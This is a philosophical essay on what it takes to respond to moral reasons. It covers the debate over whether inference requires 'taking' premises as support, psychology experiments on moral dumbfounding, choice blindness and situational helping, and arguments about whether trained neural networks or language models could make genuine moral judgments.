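Luke and Drew are playing hide-and-seek. Luke sees Drew's bicycle against a tree, thinks Drew would not have left it there if he were hiding behind that tree, and decides that Drew must be behind the hedge. Luke seems to be reasoning, but he may have no concept of a premise or of one belief justifying another. If taking something as a reason means believing that it supports a conclusion, then requiring this for reasoning seems to demand too much of Luke.

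Boghossian replies that the taking can be tacit. For example, people first learn to use a phone by following explicit instructions, and later unlock it while thinking about something else. They still have the instructions, and may try to recall them if something goes wrong. He thinks the only concept a child needs is a general one of "following from", which he guesses children may acquire along with the distinction between appearance and reality, at about age three or four. This reply keeps the full taking condition but allows the taking to happen without awareness. It offers little evidence about children, and Boghossian says he does not know the empirical research.

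He does not extend the reply to animals. A piping plover feigns a broken wing to lure predators away from its nest, but it stops doing this for a particular intruder that experience has shown to be harmless. Kornblith calls this reasoning because the bird combines what it perceives with what it has stored. Boghossian objects that the depressive's thoughts also interact because of their content. But the plover's display depends on whether the intruder is dangerous, whereas nothing in the example suggests that the depressive's gloom depends on evidence about suffering.

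Boghossian excludes animals and machines mainly because he is interested in the kind of inference for which we hold thinkers responsible, and he says that he is stipulating this. We can therefore learn little from the exclusion about whether a bird or a machine could respond to reasons without being responsible for how it reasons.

Others require a simpler kind of taking. Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum (2017), in *Inferential Transitions*, argue that a thinker implicitly takes her premises to support her conclusion if rules built into her cognitive system guide the move between them. Explicit taking adds a disposition to endorse the move. A child might be capable of implicit taking, but little of the original demand remains, because a rule in someone's cognitive system may operate without her having any view about whether the premises support the conclusion. Nes, in *Sense of Natural Meaning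 in Conscious Inference*, keeps a conscious link between premise and conclusion and describes it as a sense that one thing means another, in the way that dark clouds mean rain. Luke could perhaps sense that the bicycle means Drew is elsewhere, even if he has never thought about justification.

### The case against the condition

McHugh and Way (2016) argue in *Against the Taking Condition* that these repairs are all unnecessary, because inference does not require taking. They distinguish taking one fact to support another, which means representing it as support, from treating it as support, which only means using it in a way that would be appropriate if it were support. Someone who walks across a frozen lake treats the ice as thick enough to hold her, though she may have no thought about its thickness.

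Besides the regress and the problem of children, McHugh and Way ask what could make it rational to take a reason as supporting a conclusion. A detective infers from the fingerprints on a weapon that the butler did it. If he must first believe that the fingerprints support this conclusion, that belief should be rational too. But he cannot observe that they support it, and he would normally infer this from a general principle about fingerprints, which brings back the regress. McHugh and Way accept that it helps to treat taking the fingerprints as support as an intuition, since an intuition may not need a justification of its own.

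McHugh and Way then argue that we can explain everything the condition is supposed to explain without it. For example, it would be very odd to conclude from a horoscope that you will pass a test while judging that horoscopes are no evidence. According to the condition, this is odd because you would hold contradictory beliefs about whether the horoscope supports your conclusion. Hlobil, in *Against Boghossian, Wright, and Broome on Inference*, thinks that the oddity is a better starting point for a theory of inference than the condition. McHugh and Way point out that it is just as odd to believe something while believing there is no reason to believe it. We cannot explain that by saying that every belief comes with a second belief about the reasons for it, since the second would need a third, and so on. Some combinations of attitudes may therefore be irrational without any hidden contradiction.

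Their answer to the argument from agency is similar. If a person who reasons with an aim must first believe that each inference will serve that aim, she needs practical reasoning before every inference. But practical reasoning also has an aim, so it would need further reasoning before it, and so on. They say the depressive might fail to be inferring because he is not following a rule, has no aim of reasoning, or lacks a rational disposition.

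Some philosophers who reject the taking condition still accept part of the idea behind it. They agree that a person who infers treats her premises as support for her conclusion, and that she is committed to their supporting it, because it would be irrational to keep drawing the conclusion while doubting that they do. Wright (2012) also recommends dropping the condition. Smithies, in *Inference Without the Taking Condition*, argues that the condition cannot account for all the knowledge we think people gain by inference.

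McHugh and Way make a strong case that inference does not always require a thought about support. They are less successful at explaining what replaces it. Treating something as support, in their sense, is a very weak condition, and they mention several ways to exclude the depressive but defend none of them. But their idea of commitment is useful, because it implies that a reasoner should respond if she comes to doubt a connection she has relied on.

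### Being ready to give the reason

Schlosser, in *Taking Something as a Reason for Action*, offers an account of taking that does not require a thought about reasons. Applied to the driver, it has five conditions:

- It seems to her that the man is hurt.
- This disposes her to stop.
- She is aware that it does.
- She is disposed to mention his injury when somebody asks what justifies stopping, or when she asks herself.
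- This readiness to mention it helps to cause her disposition to stop, and does so in the right way.

Here she does not need to think "his injury is a reason". Schlosser explains that "we usually reason with reasons, not about them". He allows for stronger forms of taking, in which someone is explicitly aware of a fact as a reason or has judged on reflection that it is one, but he treats these as additions.

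His account also excludes thoughts that a person rejects. George grew up among racists and is still inclined to assent to racist claims, which conflict with his considered beliefs. He does not take them as reasons if he would never offer them to justify anything he did.

Boghossian objects to a simpler view, on which a person's premises are her reasons just because she would cite them if asked. Her answer would be good evidence of her reasons, but it cannot make the premises her reasons, because it leaves open what led her to the conclusion. Schlosser's last condition is meant to solve this problem, but it seems to get the order of explanation wrong. We would expect the driver to mention the man's injury because she already sees it as a reason to stop, and her readiness to mention it seems unlikely to be what causes her to stop. One state could well explain both her stopping and her readiness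 to mention the injury, but Schlosser does not say what that state is. He keeps the requirements that the agent be aware of what moves her and be willing to answer for it, but drops the requirement that she represent the fact as a reason.

### Hills's six abilities

When someone says that a plan is immoral, we usually want to hear why. *Cognitivism about Moral Judgement*, by Alison Hills, opens with a remark to this effect by the philosopher C. A. J. Coady, who asks such critics for their reasons and not for their credentials. In an article of 2009, *Moral Testimony and Moral Epistemology*, Hills lists six abilities that make up moral understanding. If the driver understands that she ought to stop because the man is badly hurt and alone, she can:

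1. follow somebody else's explanation of why she ought to stop;
2. explain it in her own words;
3. conclude that she ought to stop from the fact that he is badly hurt and alone;
4. draw the right conclusion from similar facts in a similar case;
5. give the right explanation when told that she ought to stop;
6. give the right explanation when told the verdict in a similar case.

A passenger whose only reason for believing that he and the driver should stop is that she says so may lack most of these abilities, even if his belief is true and he has good grounds for trusting her. Philosophers disagree about what is wrong with such deference. According to *Moral Understanding and Cooperative Testimony*, Robert Hopkins thinks the passenger can gain moral knowledge this way, but that some other norm counts against relying on such testimony.

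The list rules out many of the cases that the taking condition was meant to rule out. The depressive cannot explain how his enjoyment supports a conclusion about suffering, and the parrot cannot do anything on the list. None of the six abilities is an inner act that has to accompany each verdict. They need not involve any special feeling either, if Semler (2025) is right in *Moral Agency without Consciousness* that beliefs do not. Someone who packs her passport for Zurich relies on the belief that Switzerland is a country, but there is nothing it feels like to hold that belief.

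But the nurse who no longer sees her patients' fear as a reason might pass all six tests and still comfort them out of habit. She takes their fear as a reason on this occasion only if the abilities on Hills's list helped to produce what she did.

The list may also be too narrow. Paulina Sliwa argues in *Moral Understanding as Knowing Right from Wrong* (2017) that it cannot account for the importance of first-hand experience. Someone who has been humiliated may recognise another humiliation immediately and yet struggle to explain what was wrong with it. Waggoner points out in *Idealization in Moral Understanding* (2025) that moral understanding also deepens as a person grasps the reasons *against* a verdict. A driver who could fully explain why she should stop, but could not see that her promise was any reason against stopping, would understand her situation less well than one who saw the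 reasons on both sides.

### Four grades of response

These accounts differ in how much they ask of someone who responds to a reason. We can arrange their demands in four grades.

| Grade | What it involves | The driver |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Detecting | The response depends on a feature, whether or not the feature matters in this case | She brakes whenever she sees an injured person |
| 2. Tracking | The response follows the feature where it is a reason, and not where something cancels it | She stops for an injured man, but not if paramedics are already treating him |
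| 3. Treating | She weighs the feature against others, uses it to settle further questions, and can correct how much she lets it count | She weighs his injury against her promise, calls an ambulance, and accepts that she was too quick to dismiss a head wound |
| 4. Judging | She explicitly thinks or says that the feature is a reason | "His injury is a reason to stop" |

The line between tracking a reason and treating it as a reason is not sharp, since a fixed mechanism could respond correctly to many combinations of injuries and promises. The clearest sign that a person treats a feature as a reason is that she can change how much it counts for her when somebody gives her grounds to do so.

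Nobody discussed here thinks detecting is enough, and Brandom uses the parrot to show why. Arpaly, Markovits and Mantel require tracking. So does Heering, although he defines it by what explains the actual response rather than by other cases. The implicit taking that Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum describe can also occur at this grade. Fischer and Ravizza require at least tracking, and possibly more. Lord falls between tracking and treating, because his agent must know how to use a fact as the reason it is. McHugh and Way do too, because their reasoner must not go on relying on a connection she doubts but need not be able to raise the doubt herself.

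McDowell, Sellars, Brandom, Schlosser and Hills all require some form of treating reasons as reasons, though Sellars and Hills also expect people to be able to state their grounds. Boghossian requires it too, and adds that a person must treat something as a reason because of a state, possibly tacit, that represents the support it gives. Kant and Korsgaard require that an agent be able to judge explicitly that something is a reason, but not that she do so every time she acts. Sliwa and Johnson King are harder to place, because their theories of moral worth require a concern for whether the *action* is right, which an agent could have without any view about which facts are reasons.

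The most plausible requirement for moral judgment seems to be treating considerations as reasons. Requiring an explicit judgment that they are reasons is too demanding, because it would exclude a child who says that hitting is wrong because it hurts, changes her mind about an accident, and has never used the word "reason". Merely tracking reasons is not enough, because something could do that without reaching a verdict or being able to reconsider one.

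But Huck's mistaken judgment that he ought to turn Jim in shows that a higher grade does not guarantee the lower ones. To judge well, a person must also track the reasons that actually exist.

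## What experiments on people show about their own responsiveness

People are the standard example of creatures that make moral judgments, so a definition that excluded most of them would be too strict. Philosophers can stipulate why the driver or the nurse in an example acts as she does, but psychologists have to find out what moves real people. Some of their best-known results seem to show that people condemn actions without being able to give a reason, and that trivial circumstances determine whether people help a stranger.

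### Condemning without a reason

In *Moral dumbfounding*, Björklund, Haidt and Murphy (2000) told about 30 undergraduates at the University of Virginia a story about Julie and Mark, a brother and sister who decide to have sex while on holiday together. The pair use two kinds of contraception, enjoy it, decide not to do it again and keep it secret, which makes them feel closer. An experimenter argued against whatever reasons the students gave for condemning them. The students also heard a story about cannibalism and, according to *The causal cognition of wrong doing*, one about a man who has to steal to save his wife's life, which the experimenters expected to prompt ordinary moral reasoning.

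Only 20% of the students said at first that what Julie and Mark did was all right, and 32% said so by the end. Many of the others ran out of arguments and said they just knew it was wrong. Jonathan Haidt called this "moral dumbfounding" and concluded that moral judgments usually come from a quick intuition, and that people look for reasons afterwards.

But Royzman, Kim and Leeman (2015), in *The curious tale of Julie and Mark*, suspected that the students still had reasons because they didn't believe the story. They asked 24 students to rate, from 0 to 100, how believable it was that the relationship would not suffer, and the average answer was 25. They then repeated the interview with 28 other students, of whom 21 condemned the siblings. Fifteen of these 21 said at some point that they had no strong reason but just felt it was wrong, yet all 21 still expected the siblings or people close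 to them to suffer. When the interviewer pointed out such inconsistencies, most said they had felt pressure to drop their reasons or had thought they were supposed to assume nobody was harmed.

In a third study, with 53 students, Royzman and colleagues counted students as dumbfounded only if they accepted that the siblings did no harm, held that harmless violations of a norm are acceptable, and condemned the siblings anyway. Four students met all three conditions. In follow-up interviews, two of them revised one of their answers and another explained that he had only been reporting the usual norm, which left one student of the 53 who counted as dumbfounded.

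The psychologists McHugh, McGann and colleagues, in *Reasons or Rationalisations*, reply that people may agree with a reason that played no part in their judgment. Someone who declines a swim because it is too much effort may say "exactly!" when his friend adds that the beach will be crowded, but the crowd was not why he declined. They therefore excluded people only if they had endorsed a reason and also given it in their own words. In their largest study, with 502 people, 88 chose the answer "It's wrong but I can't think of a reason". How many of them count as dumbfounded depends heavily on the rule for excluding people:

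| People excluded | Still dumbfounded, out of 502 |
|---|---|
| Nobody | 88 (18%) |
| Anyone who endorsed a reason based on harm or on breaking a norm | 9 (2%) |
| Only those who also gave that reason in their own words | 52 (10%) |
| As above, but a harm reason counts only if the person also condemns risky activities in general, boxing and contact sports | 69 (14%) |

McHugh and colleagues are right that endorsing a reason is weak evidence that the person judged on the basis of it, but their last requirement is too strict. Someone can object to siblings risking their relationship and see nothing wrong with boxing, because boxers know the risks and a family is different from a sport. If morality can't be codified, as McDowell thinks, we should expect a consideration to count in one case and not in another.

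People also often fail to state a reason when it is obvious. In *Just wrong?*, McHugh, Zhang and colleagues (2023) gave several stories to people in China and India and to a mainly Middle Eastern and North African group. Between 9% and 38% were dumbfounded, depending on the story and the group. In one story, a man pushes somebody off a bridge to stop a runaway trolley from killing five people. Of 181 Indian participants, 47 said that this was wrong but that they couldn't think of a reason. The victim's death very likely influenced their judgment. They may have meant that they couldn't answer the argument for saving the five, which is different from being unable to say why the push was wrong.

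People can therefore respond to a reason that they fail to state. To test whether they do, an experimenter would have to change the reasons and see whether the verdict changed. The dumbfounding interview is meant to do this by removing the harm, but it doesn't work on people who think the harm is still there. In the study of 53 students, those who could not believe that the siblings' relationship would survive intact were much more likely to condemn them, and disgust no longer predicted condemnation once the analysis accounted for this disbelief. We would expect this if the students were responding to harm, although people who already think an act is wrong may also be quicker to imagine that it does damage.

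### Arguing for the opposite view

Hall, Johansson and Strandberg (2012), in *Lifting the Veil of Morality*, asked 160 people in a Swedish park to rate their agreement with 12 moral statements, on subjects such as government surveillance of e-mail. The questionnaire was rigged so that by the time people turned back to the first page, a slip of paper had come away, reversing the meaning of two statements but leaving the ratings unchanged. The experimenters then asked them to read out some of their answers and explain them.

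Participants corrected just under half of the reversals, and 69% missed at least one. They noticed more when their opinions were strong, but about a third of the reversals went unnoticed even when the original rating was at the end of the scale. Independent raters, who didn't know the original answers, read transcripts of the explanations and judged that 53% of participants had argued unequivocally, at least once, for the opposite of what they had said a few minutes earlier. Hall and colleagues call the failure to notice such reversals "choice blindness".

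Some people may notice the swap but be too polite to mention it. In *Restoring sight in choice blindness*, Grassi, Hoeppe and colleagues (2025) had 41 people choose between photographs and then sometimes showed them the one they had rejected. They objected to only 56% of the swaps at the time, but afterwards they correctly picked out 84%. Their pupils also widened at swaps they had not objected to. Of the ten people who never objected, nine said they had thought the wrong pictures were part of the experiment. But in a second experiment, with 23 people and photographs of faces, participants remembered the swaps much less well, and neither experiment involved moral opinions. Hall and colleagues had also asked people afterwards, with increasingly strong hints, whether anything had seemed wrong, and found few additional detections.

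The participants also had good evidence for the wrong conclusion, since a sheet of paper with their own marks on it is normally a reliable guide to what they answered. In *Depolarizing American voters*, which used the same method for political attitudes, people corrected 12% of the changes when the experimenters used a magic trick, and 41% in another experiment that used a computer. The two experiments differed in other ways too, but people may be more willing to trust their memory when they can blame a computer fault.

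People who defended the reversed statement on surveillance gave considerations that do favour it, and their arguments matched the strength of the rating in front of them, so choice blindness does not show that people are indifferent to reasons. The experiment shows that a fluent explanation can be sincere and relevant without describing what led to the original answer, a problem that also affects language models' explanations. The result counts against any criterion that takes a person's reasons to be whatever she would cite if asked. It also suggests that many people's opinions on such questions are less settled than their ratings imply, which is not always a fault when there is a lot to say on both sides.

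### The hurried seminarians

In December 1970, Darley and Batson (1973, *From Jerusalem to Jericho*) had students at Princeton Theological Seminary walk one at a time to another building to record a short talk. Some were to talk about jobs for seminary graduates and others about the Good Samaritan, the biblical traveller who stops for a wounded stranger. Some were told that they were late, some that they should go straight over and some that they had a few minutes to spare. On the way, each student passed a man slumped in a doorway, who coughed and groaned.

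Of the 40 students, 16 offered some kind of help. The rate was 63% among the unhurried, 45% in the middle group and 10% (one student out of ten) among those who were late. Stanford SPARQ, a centre for applied social psychology, uses the 63% figure to recommend slowing down. The subject of the talk made no statistically significant difference, although 53% of those due to speak on the parable helped, compared with 29% of the others. With only 40 people, the study could easily have missed a real effect of that size.

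The students' hurry was also a reason of sorts, because somebody was waiting for them. In 1978 Batson and other colleagues varied how hurried participants were and how much the experimenter needed them to arrive. Among people in a hurry, 70% helped when their arrival hardly mattered, but only 10% did when it was important. This suggests that many of the students noticed the man in the doorway but were torn between helping him and arriving on time, and gave too much weight to arriving on time.

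Croom (2014) reviews this experiment and three others that critics have used against the idea of stable virtues. In one of the others, by Isen and Levin (1972), 14 of the 16 people who found a coin in a public telephone then helped a stranger pick up dropped papers, but only one of the 25 who found no coin did so. This result casts more doubt on people's responsiveness to reasons than the experiment above does, because finding a coin is not a reason to help. However, Blevins and Murphy found no such effect when they repeated the study in 1974.

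Other surprising influences have also held up poorly when retested. A famous pair of experiments, with 30 people each, reported that reading words associated with old age makes people walk more slowly. FORRT's *Reversals & Replications*, a catalogue of retested findings, lists this result as reversed and cites a replication with 120 people that found very little difference. Findings on other topics often fail to replicate too; according to Replication Index, a large project reported in 2026 that only about half of originally significant findings replicated. However, a 2011 meta-analysis by Peter Fischer and colleagues, covering more than 7,000 people, confirmed that people are less likely to help when others are present, though the effect was weaker in dangerous emergencies. The presence of others is relevant to whether one's own help is needed. These few examples suggest that influences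 with no rational connection to helping have held up worst.

Dana Nelkin (2005), in *Freedom, Responsibility and the Challenge of Situationism*, argues that the real threat from such experiments is to the belief that people can act for good reasons, whether or not they have stable characters. She thinks the experiments raise a serious question about whether people have this ability in particular situations, but do not show that people lack it in general. Manuel Vargas goes further in *Situationism and Moral Responsibility* (2013). He argues that a person may be able to respond to one kind of consideration in one kind of setting but not elsewhere, so responsiveness to reasons is not a single, fixed capacity, and societies can strengthen it by changing the settings. Michael McKenna and Brandon Warmke (2017), in *Does Situationism Threaten Free Will and Moral Responsibility?*, defend what they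 call "pessimistic realism", the view that people respond to reasons less well than they like to think, but well enough to be responsible for much of what they do, and that they can learn to resist some situational influences.

Vargas's view conflicts with Fischer and Ravizza's claim that someone who can react to one reason to act differently can react to any such reason. If a student would have stopped when he had five minutes to spare, Fischer and Ravizza would conclude that he could also have stopped when he was late. Vargas would want evidence about late students. His view fits the data better, and it implies that a reasonable criterion of moral judgment must allow for poor performance in some circumstances. But the experiments measured helping, not judgment, and a student who hurried past may still have thought that he ought to have stopped.

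### Psychopathy

Psychopaths are a harder test, because they are thought to lack a sensitivity that other people have. Psychologists diagnose psychopathy from traits such as callousness, manipulativeness and persistent antisocial behaviour. Fischer and Ravizza use their receptivity condition to exempt certain psychopaths from moral responsibility, assuming that these people cannot recognise moral reasons. Whether any real person fits that description is an empirical question.

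James Blair (1995) tested psychopaths with a task first used on children. Most children say that hitting somebody would be wrong even if the teacher allowed it, but that talking in class would then be fine. Hitting is a moral offence, while talking in class is a conventional one. Blair compared ten psychopaths in British high-security hospitals with ten other patients there who had also committed serious crimes. The psychopaths did not distinguish between the two kinds of offence, and they mentioned the victim's suffering less often. Unexpectedly, they treated the conventional offences as wrong even if the authorities allowed them. Blair suggested that they wanted to show how much they had reformed.

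Eyal Aharoni and colleagues (2012) changed the task so that this strategy would not work. They told 109 prisoners that half of the acts on a list were morally wrong regardless of rules, and asked them which. Overall psychopathy scores did not predict the prisoners' accuracy, although some components of the scores did. They concluded that there is too little evidence to say that psychopaths cannot know what is morally wrong.

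This removes the main experimental support for the claim that psychopaths can't recognize moral reasons, but it doesn't show that they can. A prisoner could sort the list correctly without treating the victim's pain as a reason for anything. He could just remember what other people condemn, as an atheist can say which foods a religion forbids. Fischer and Ravizza leave open whether that would be enough for receptivity. If he does recognize that pain is a reason not to hurt people but doesn't care, he makes moral judgments and ignores them.

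### Educated intuitions

Even if Haidt is right that most moral judgments are quick intuitions, those intuitions may still be responses to reasons. Peter Railton (2014), in *The Affective Dog and Its Rational Tale*, argues that the emotional system learns expectations of risk and benefit from experience and adjusts them when they prove wrong, so a feeling of unease can reflect information that a person cannot put into words. Railton compares Julie and Mark to siblings who play Russian roulette and are unhurt. Their luck does not make the game acceptable, and someone who felt that they should not have played would be right even if she explained it badly.

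Hanno Sauer, in *Moral Judgments as Educated Intuitions* (2017), stresses the role of earlier reasoning. People think through a kind of case, discuss it, correct one another, and eventually respond without thinking, as an experienced driver changes gear. McHugh and colleagues describe a similar process in their study of non-Western groups. In their account, people practise sorting actions into right and wrong each time they deliberately use a rule, and with enough practice in different settings the sorting becomes automatic.

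The same process can also produce an intuition with no reasoning behind it. *Moral Judgment as Categorization (MJAC)* points out that people seldom discuss taboos. They learn that incest is wrong from other people's disgust and a quick change of subject, so they get no practice in explaining why. This would explain why questions about incest dumbfound them, but it also means we cannot assume that a confident intuition is an educated one. Sauer also counts an intuition as educated only if reasoning can still correct it. For example, a nurse who has learned to distrust a certain kind of patient should become less distrustful when she learns that her early cases were unusual.

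Emma Borg, a philosopher who defends the everyday view that people act on their beliefs and desires, makes a similar case for mental shortcuts. She told Mölder (2025), in *We Are Reasons-Responsive Creatures*, that people are "generally reasons-responsive", though not always and not always properly. She argues that shortcuts, which psychologists often treat as proof of irrationality, prove it only if they are blind habits. Someone who uses a rule of thumb based on a little of the evidence is still responding to that evidence, and this may be the rational way to decide when time is limited.

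Borg also points to how well people predict one another by assuming that they act for reasons. In an example she takes from the philosopher Jerry Fodor, a lecturer says on the telephone that she will be on the three o'clock flight next Thursday, and because of that one sentence two people turn up at the same airport. If one of them is missing, the most likely explanation is a problem with the airline. This is good evidence that people act on motivating reasons, but weaker evidence that they respond to moral ones, because a swindler is just as easy to predict in this way. Borg's point about shortcuts is more useful for understanding moral judgment. A driver who stops for a stranger because he is bleeding has considered only one fact, but she may still be responding to his need, provided that she would drive on if she learned that the blood was fake.

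## Arguments over whether a trained network could qualify

People count as moral judges even though they are often hurried, inconsistent and unable to explain themselves, so similar failings alone would not disqualify a neural network. But several philosophers argue that networks have a deeper problem that better answers would not fix. Others think a network could acquire moral sensitivity much as a person does.

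### Rules, weights and brains

Purves, Jenkins and Strawser (2015), in *Autonomous Machines, Moral Judgment, and Acting for the Right Reasons*, object to autonomous weapons, which would choose their own targets. One of their arguments is that a machine runs on a program, which is a set of rules, so no program can replace moral judgment if McDowell is right that morality cannot be codified.

An example from Graff (2024) illustrates a good objection to a machine that works from a list of moral rules. A robot reminds an elderly man to take his medicine and must decide whether to alert his family if he refuses. Its programmers could tell it to do so whenever his life is at risk, but the right answer also depends on whether he is competent to decide for himself and whether his family is overbearing. They could add that the family must be "appropriately concerned", but then the robot would need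 rules for recognising appropriate concern, which people show through how often they visit, what they say and their tone of voice.

Nobody writes moral rules into a neural network, since training sets its weights. As Semler points out, the objection that morality cannot be codified applies to machines programmed to follow moral rules, and a machine need not work that way.

A critic could reply that the rulebook is merely hidden. A trained network is a finite list of weights with some arithmetic for combining them, and it applies both mechanically to every input. The critic's argument would be:

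1. No finite set of rules, applied mechanically, captures what morality requires in every case.
2. A trained network is a finite set of rules, applied mechanically.
3. So no trained network captures what morality requires in every case.

The argument works only if "rules" means the same thing in both premises. If "rules" covers any finite procedure, the first premise is false wherever the number of possible cases is finite and each has a right answer, because a table could list every case with its answer. For descriptions of 1,000 words drawn from a vocabulary of 100,000, the table would have (10⁵)¹⁰⁰⁰ = 10⁵⁰⁰⁰ lines, which is finite but far too many for anyone to write out.

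McDowell does not deny that such tables are mathematically possible, but by "rules" he means principles from which a person's moral verdicts follow. An instruction to multiply one number by 0.37 and add it to another is not such a principle, since it doesn't refer to promises or injuries and nobody could use it to justify a verdict. The second premise is therefore false in McDowell's sense of "rules".

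The argument would also count against moral judgment in people. A human brain has a finite number of neurons, with something like 100 trillion connections between them, and the strengths of those connections do much to determine how a person responds. If a network's finite weights are a hidden codification, the brain's finite connections probably are too. A critic could reply that brains do something no finite procedure can even approximate, but that claim about biology is controversial, and the uncodifiability of morality doesn't support it. McDowell himself allows that a scientist might predict a pupil's answers from the mechanism in the pupil's brain.

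Brains keep changing, and a person can revise her outlook when it handles a case badly, whereas a network's weights often stay fixed after training. This is a reason to doubt that such a network will keep judging well as society changes, but not a reason to doubt that it can judge now.

### Moral skill as trained perception

The philosopher Paul Churchland thinks that human moral skill never consisted of rules. A small network can learn to tell a happy face from a frightened one without being given rules about features such as eyebrows, because training adjusts its connections so that it responds to the emotion and little else. Churchland argues that people learn to recognise evasion, hostility and looming social trouble in the same way, and that a person's moral wisdom is the resulting arrangement of connections in her brain.

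Jonathan Dancy, who thinks that moral reasoning does not need principles, was also interested in networks as a model of moral learning. In 2006 Marcello Guarini trained a network on 60 college students' moral intuitions about a set of examples. Graff reports that the network generalized to new examples with some accuracy. This shows that a system can go on to new cases without anyone having stated a principle, but it does not show which features of the cases the network's answers depended on.

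Railton (2020), in *Ethical Learning, Natural and Artificial*, describes how babies learn about other people with relatively little explicit teaching. They watch, form expectations and adjust them when they turn out wrong, and so build models of what others want and believe. By three or four, children in a range of cultures will resist an adult's rule if they think it harmful or unfair, and will give that as their reason. Railton concludes that moral sensitivity grows out of general learning abilities, which machines might share. Language is a precedent, since networks have learned much of its structure from large bodies of text without anyone programming in a grammar.

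Railton also polled students in ethics lectures about runaway trolleys. In one case, you can save five people only by beckoning to a large man, who will step onto the track and stop the trolley with his body. Between 60% and 70% of students usually said you should not beckon. In another case, you wave five workers off the track, but a sixth man sees you, steps in the same direction and is killed. Between 70% and 90% said you should wave.

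Beckoning and waving each lead one man to his death and save five others. In informal polls, which Railton treats as only suggestive, most students said they would trust a roommate less for beckoning, but few said so about waving. Railton suggests that they were imagining what kind of person would do each thing, using a model of people that they had learned from experience and could not easily put into words. If he is right, a moral judgment can rest on a great deal of structured knowledge even when no known principle yields it.

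This makes it plausible that a network could learn to track moral reasons. Railton defines sensitivity to ethical concerns as a reliable capacity to detect ethically relevant features and respond to them appropriately. A system could have this capacity without treating those features as reasons. The children who resist an unfair rule do more, because they use its unfairness to criticise it. They have also learned from people who looked after them, played with them and needed their help. Railton thinks that machines may likewise have to learn as partners in shared tasks, so the argument does not imply that every network trained on enough examples will learn what children learn.

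### The robot and the gluten-free bread

Graff accepts that networks are more flexible than lists of rules, but doubts that they will generalise from moral examples as people do. Suppose the robot's patient must avoid gluten and sometimes forgets. The robot learns from examples to intervene when he tries to buy bread. Then gluten-free bread comes onto the market. A human carer would know that the point was to protect him from gluten. The robot may have learned only to respond to things that look like bread, and if so, it will stop him from buying food that is safe for him. Network B makes the same kind of mistake when it ignores a stroke because the description does not mention blood.

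In Graff's view, the human carer sees the point because she shares a form of life with the people who taught her. Part of that form of life is biological, such as the tendency to look where somebody points, and the rest comes from upbringing. A parent who tells a child that she did wrong also shows her what was wrong with it, perhaps by asking how she would feel if it happened to her. A network, Graff says, receives only a label marking an act as wrong, or a rating of how wrong it is. If it makes a mistake, nobody can explain the mistake to it. Its trainers can only supply more examples, and it cannot confirm that it has understood what they are examples of.

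Graff concludes that we could not reliably predict that a network would do the right thing as often as a good person, not that it never could. A run of correct answers does not rule out later mistakes, as Wittgenstein's pupil shows, and image classifiers sometimes make bizarre ones. A change too slight for people to notice can make a classifier label a panda as a gibbon. With people we have other evidence, such as the reasons they give and how they give them, but Graff thinks we can interpret this evidence only in beings who share enough of our background. Even if this argument about what we could know succeeds, a network might still make moral judgments without our being able to tell.

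Language models do not fit Graff's description of training, because the text they learn from contains much more than labels. People who write about gluten explain what it does to someone with coeliac disease, complain about needlessly strict diets and admit to mistakes. A network that learns to predict such text is trained on people's reasons for avoiding bread as well as examples of them avoiding it. Users can also explain a mistake to a language model. If a user writes that the new loaf contains no gluten, the model's next answer can take that into account.

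Graff concedes that language models have learned a seemingly uncodifiable skill to a significant extent, but thinks moral situations are harder. They include sights, sounds and shared memories that are difficult to put into a training example, and new technologies keep creating situations that no example covered. The missing sights, sounds and memories matter less when the task is to judge a written case, because a human reader also has only the description. New situations are difficult for people too, though Graff thinks people usually grasp intuitively when something new is morally relevant.

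For McDowell, people enter the space of reasons by learning a language, and a language model learns from text written by people who have done so. But a child also learns from other people, who hold her to what she says, and from finding out what happens when she hurts them. Later stages of training correct a model by rewarding some replies over others, but a reward is more like a bare label than an explanation. It is unclear how much of a moral education a learner can get from what other people have said without taking part in the conversation.

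Correcting a network within a conversation also has limits. The correction usually changes only the text the network is working from, not its weights, so the effect is lost once that text is gone. By contrast, a carer who hears about gluten-free bread on Monday will normally still remember it on Friday.

Training on language also makes it harder to interpret signs of understanding. When a child says "I see your point", we have some reason to expect her to behave differently, because people who say this often do. A language model has learned from many examples of people saying such things and can say them at the right moment whether or not its later verdicts will change. Language models readily give the signs that Graff worried networks could not give at all, but these signs are weaker evidence until somebody checks them against the model's verdicts in new cases.

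### The sociopathic soldier

Another argument from Purves and colleagues would apply even to a machine whose verdicts were always correct. They imagine a sociopathic soldier who fights within the rules but does not count harm to people as a reason against an action. Most of us would be uneasy about sending him to war, and more so about a policy of recruiting many soldiers like him. Purves and colleagues argue that autonomous weapons would be like this soldier, because they could not act for the right reasons either. They consider this a serious objection, but one that large enough benefits could outweigh.

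The soldier is a more alarming version of Kant's merchant, but we know his motives only by stipulation. To extend the conclusion to machines, Purves and colleagues also need the premise that no machine can take harm as a reason. On one account they consider, taking harm as a reason means having something like a belief that it counts against an action. On the other, it means that the harm strikes the agent as salient when she thinks about the action. They say that artificial intelligence can have neither attitude.

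That claim was reasonable for the machines Purves and colleagues had in mind, narrow systems that could select targets but not hold a conversation. Applied to all machines, it assumes what the argument is supposed to prove. They also say that their objection fits Markovits's coincidence thesis, but that thesis does not require an agent to believe that the considerations that move her are reasons. Under this weaker standard, the question is whether a machine can have motives at all, and the example of the soldier does not help answer it.

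### Whether a judge has to feel

Carissa Véliz argues that algorithms cannot respond to moral reasons because they are not sentient, meaning they cannot feel pleasure or pain. She calls them "moral zombies". Semler quotes her as saying that an agent must "feel the pull" of reasons to respond to them. Véliz thinks a moral agent must have some sense of what pleasure and pain are, though it need not have experienced every kind of pain.

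Semler divides responsiveness to moral reasons into three capacities and argues that none of them requires consciousness. Suppose Aleks can take a short way home that would injure a bystander or a longer way that would injure nobody. He needs to notice that the injury is morally relevant, recognise it as a reason against the short route, and choose his route accordingly. Someone can have one of these capacities and be weak in another. For example, they may know that pain is a reason not to do something but be bad at telling from people's faces when they are in pain.

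People often rely on feelings for all three, but Semler thinks there are other ways to get the same information. We can learn from a report that somebody is in pain, for example, and we sometimes weigh considerations without feeling drawn to either side. If we found out that feelings had played no part in someone's thoughtful moral decisions, we would not conclude that the person was unresponsive to reasons.

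Véliz could say that such a person still draws on past experience of pleasure and pain. Semler doubts that extrapolating from one's own experience explains moral understanding. Someone who has been sad should not claim on that basis to understand severe depression, and people can understand why it is wrong to make an octopus suffer even though they cannot imagine being one. Semler admits that the people in these examples are all conscious, so moral understanding without any consciousness remains speculative.

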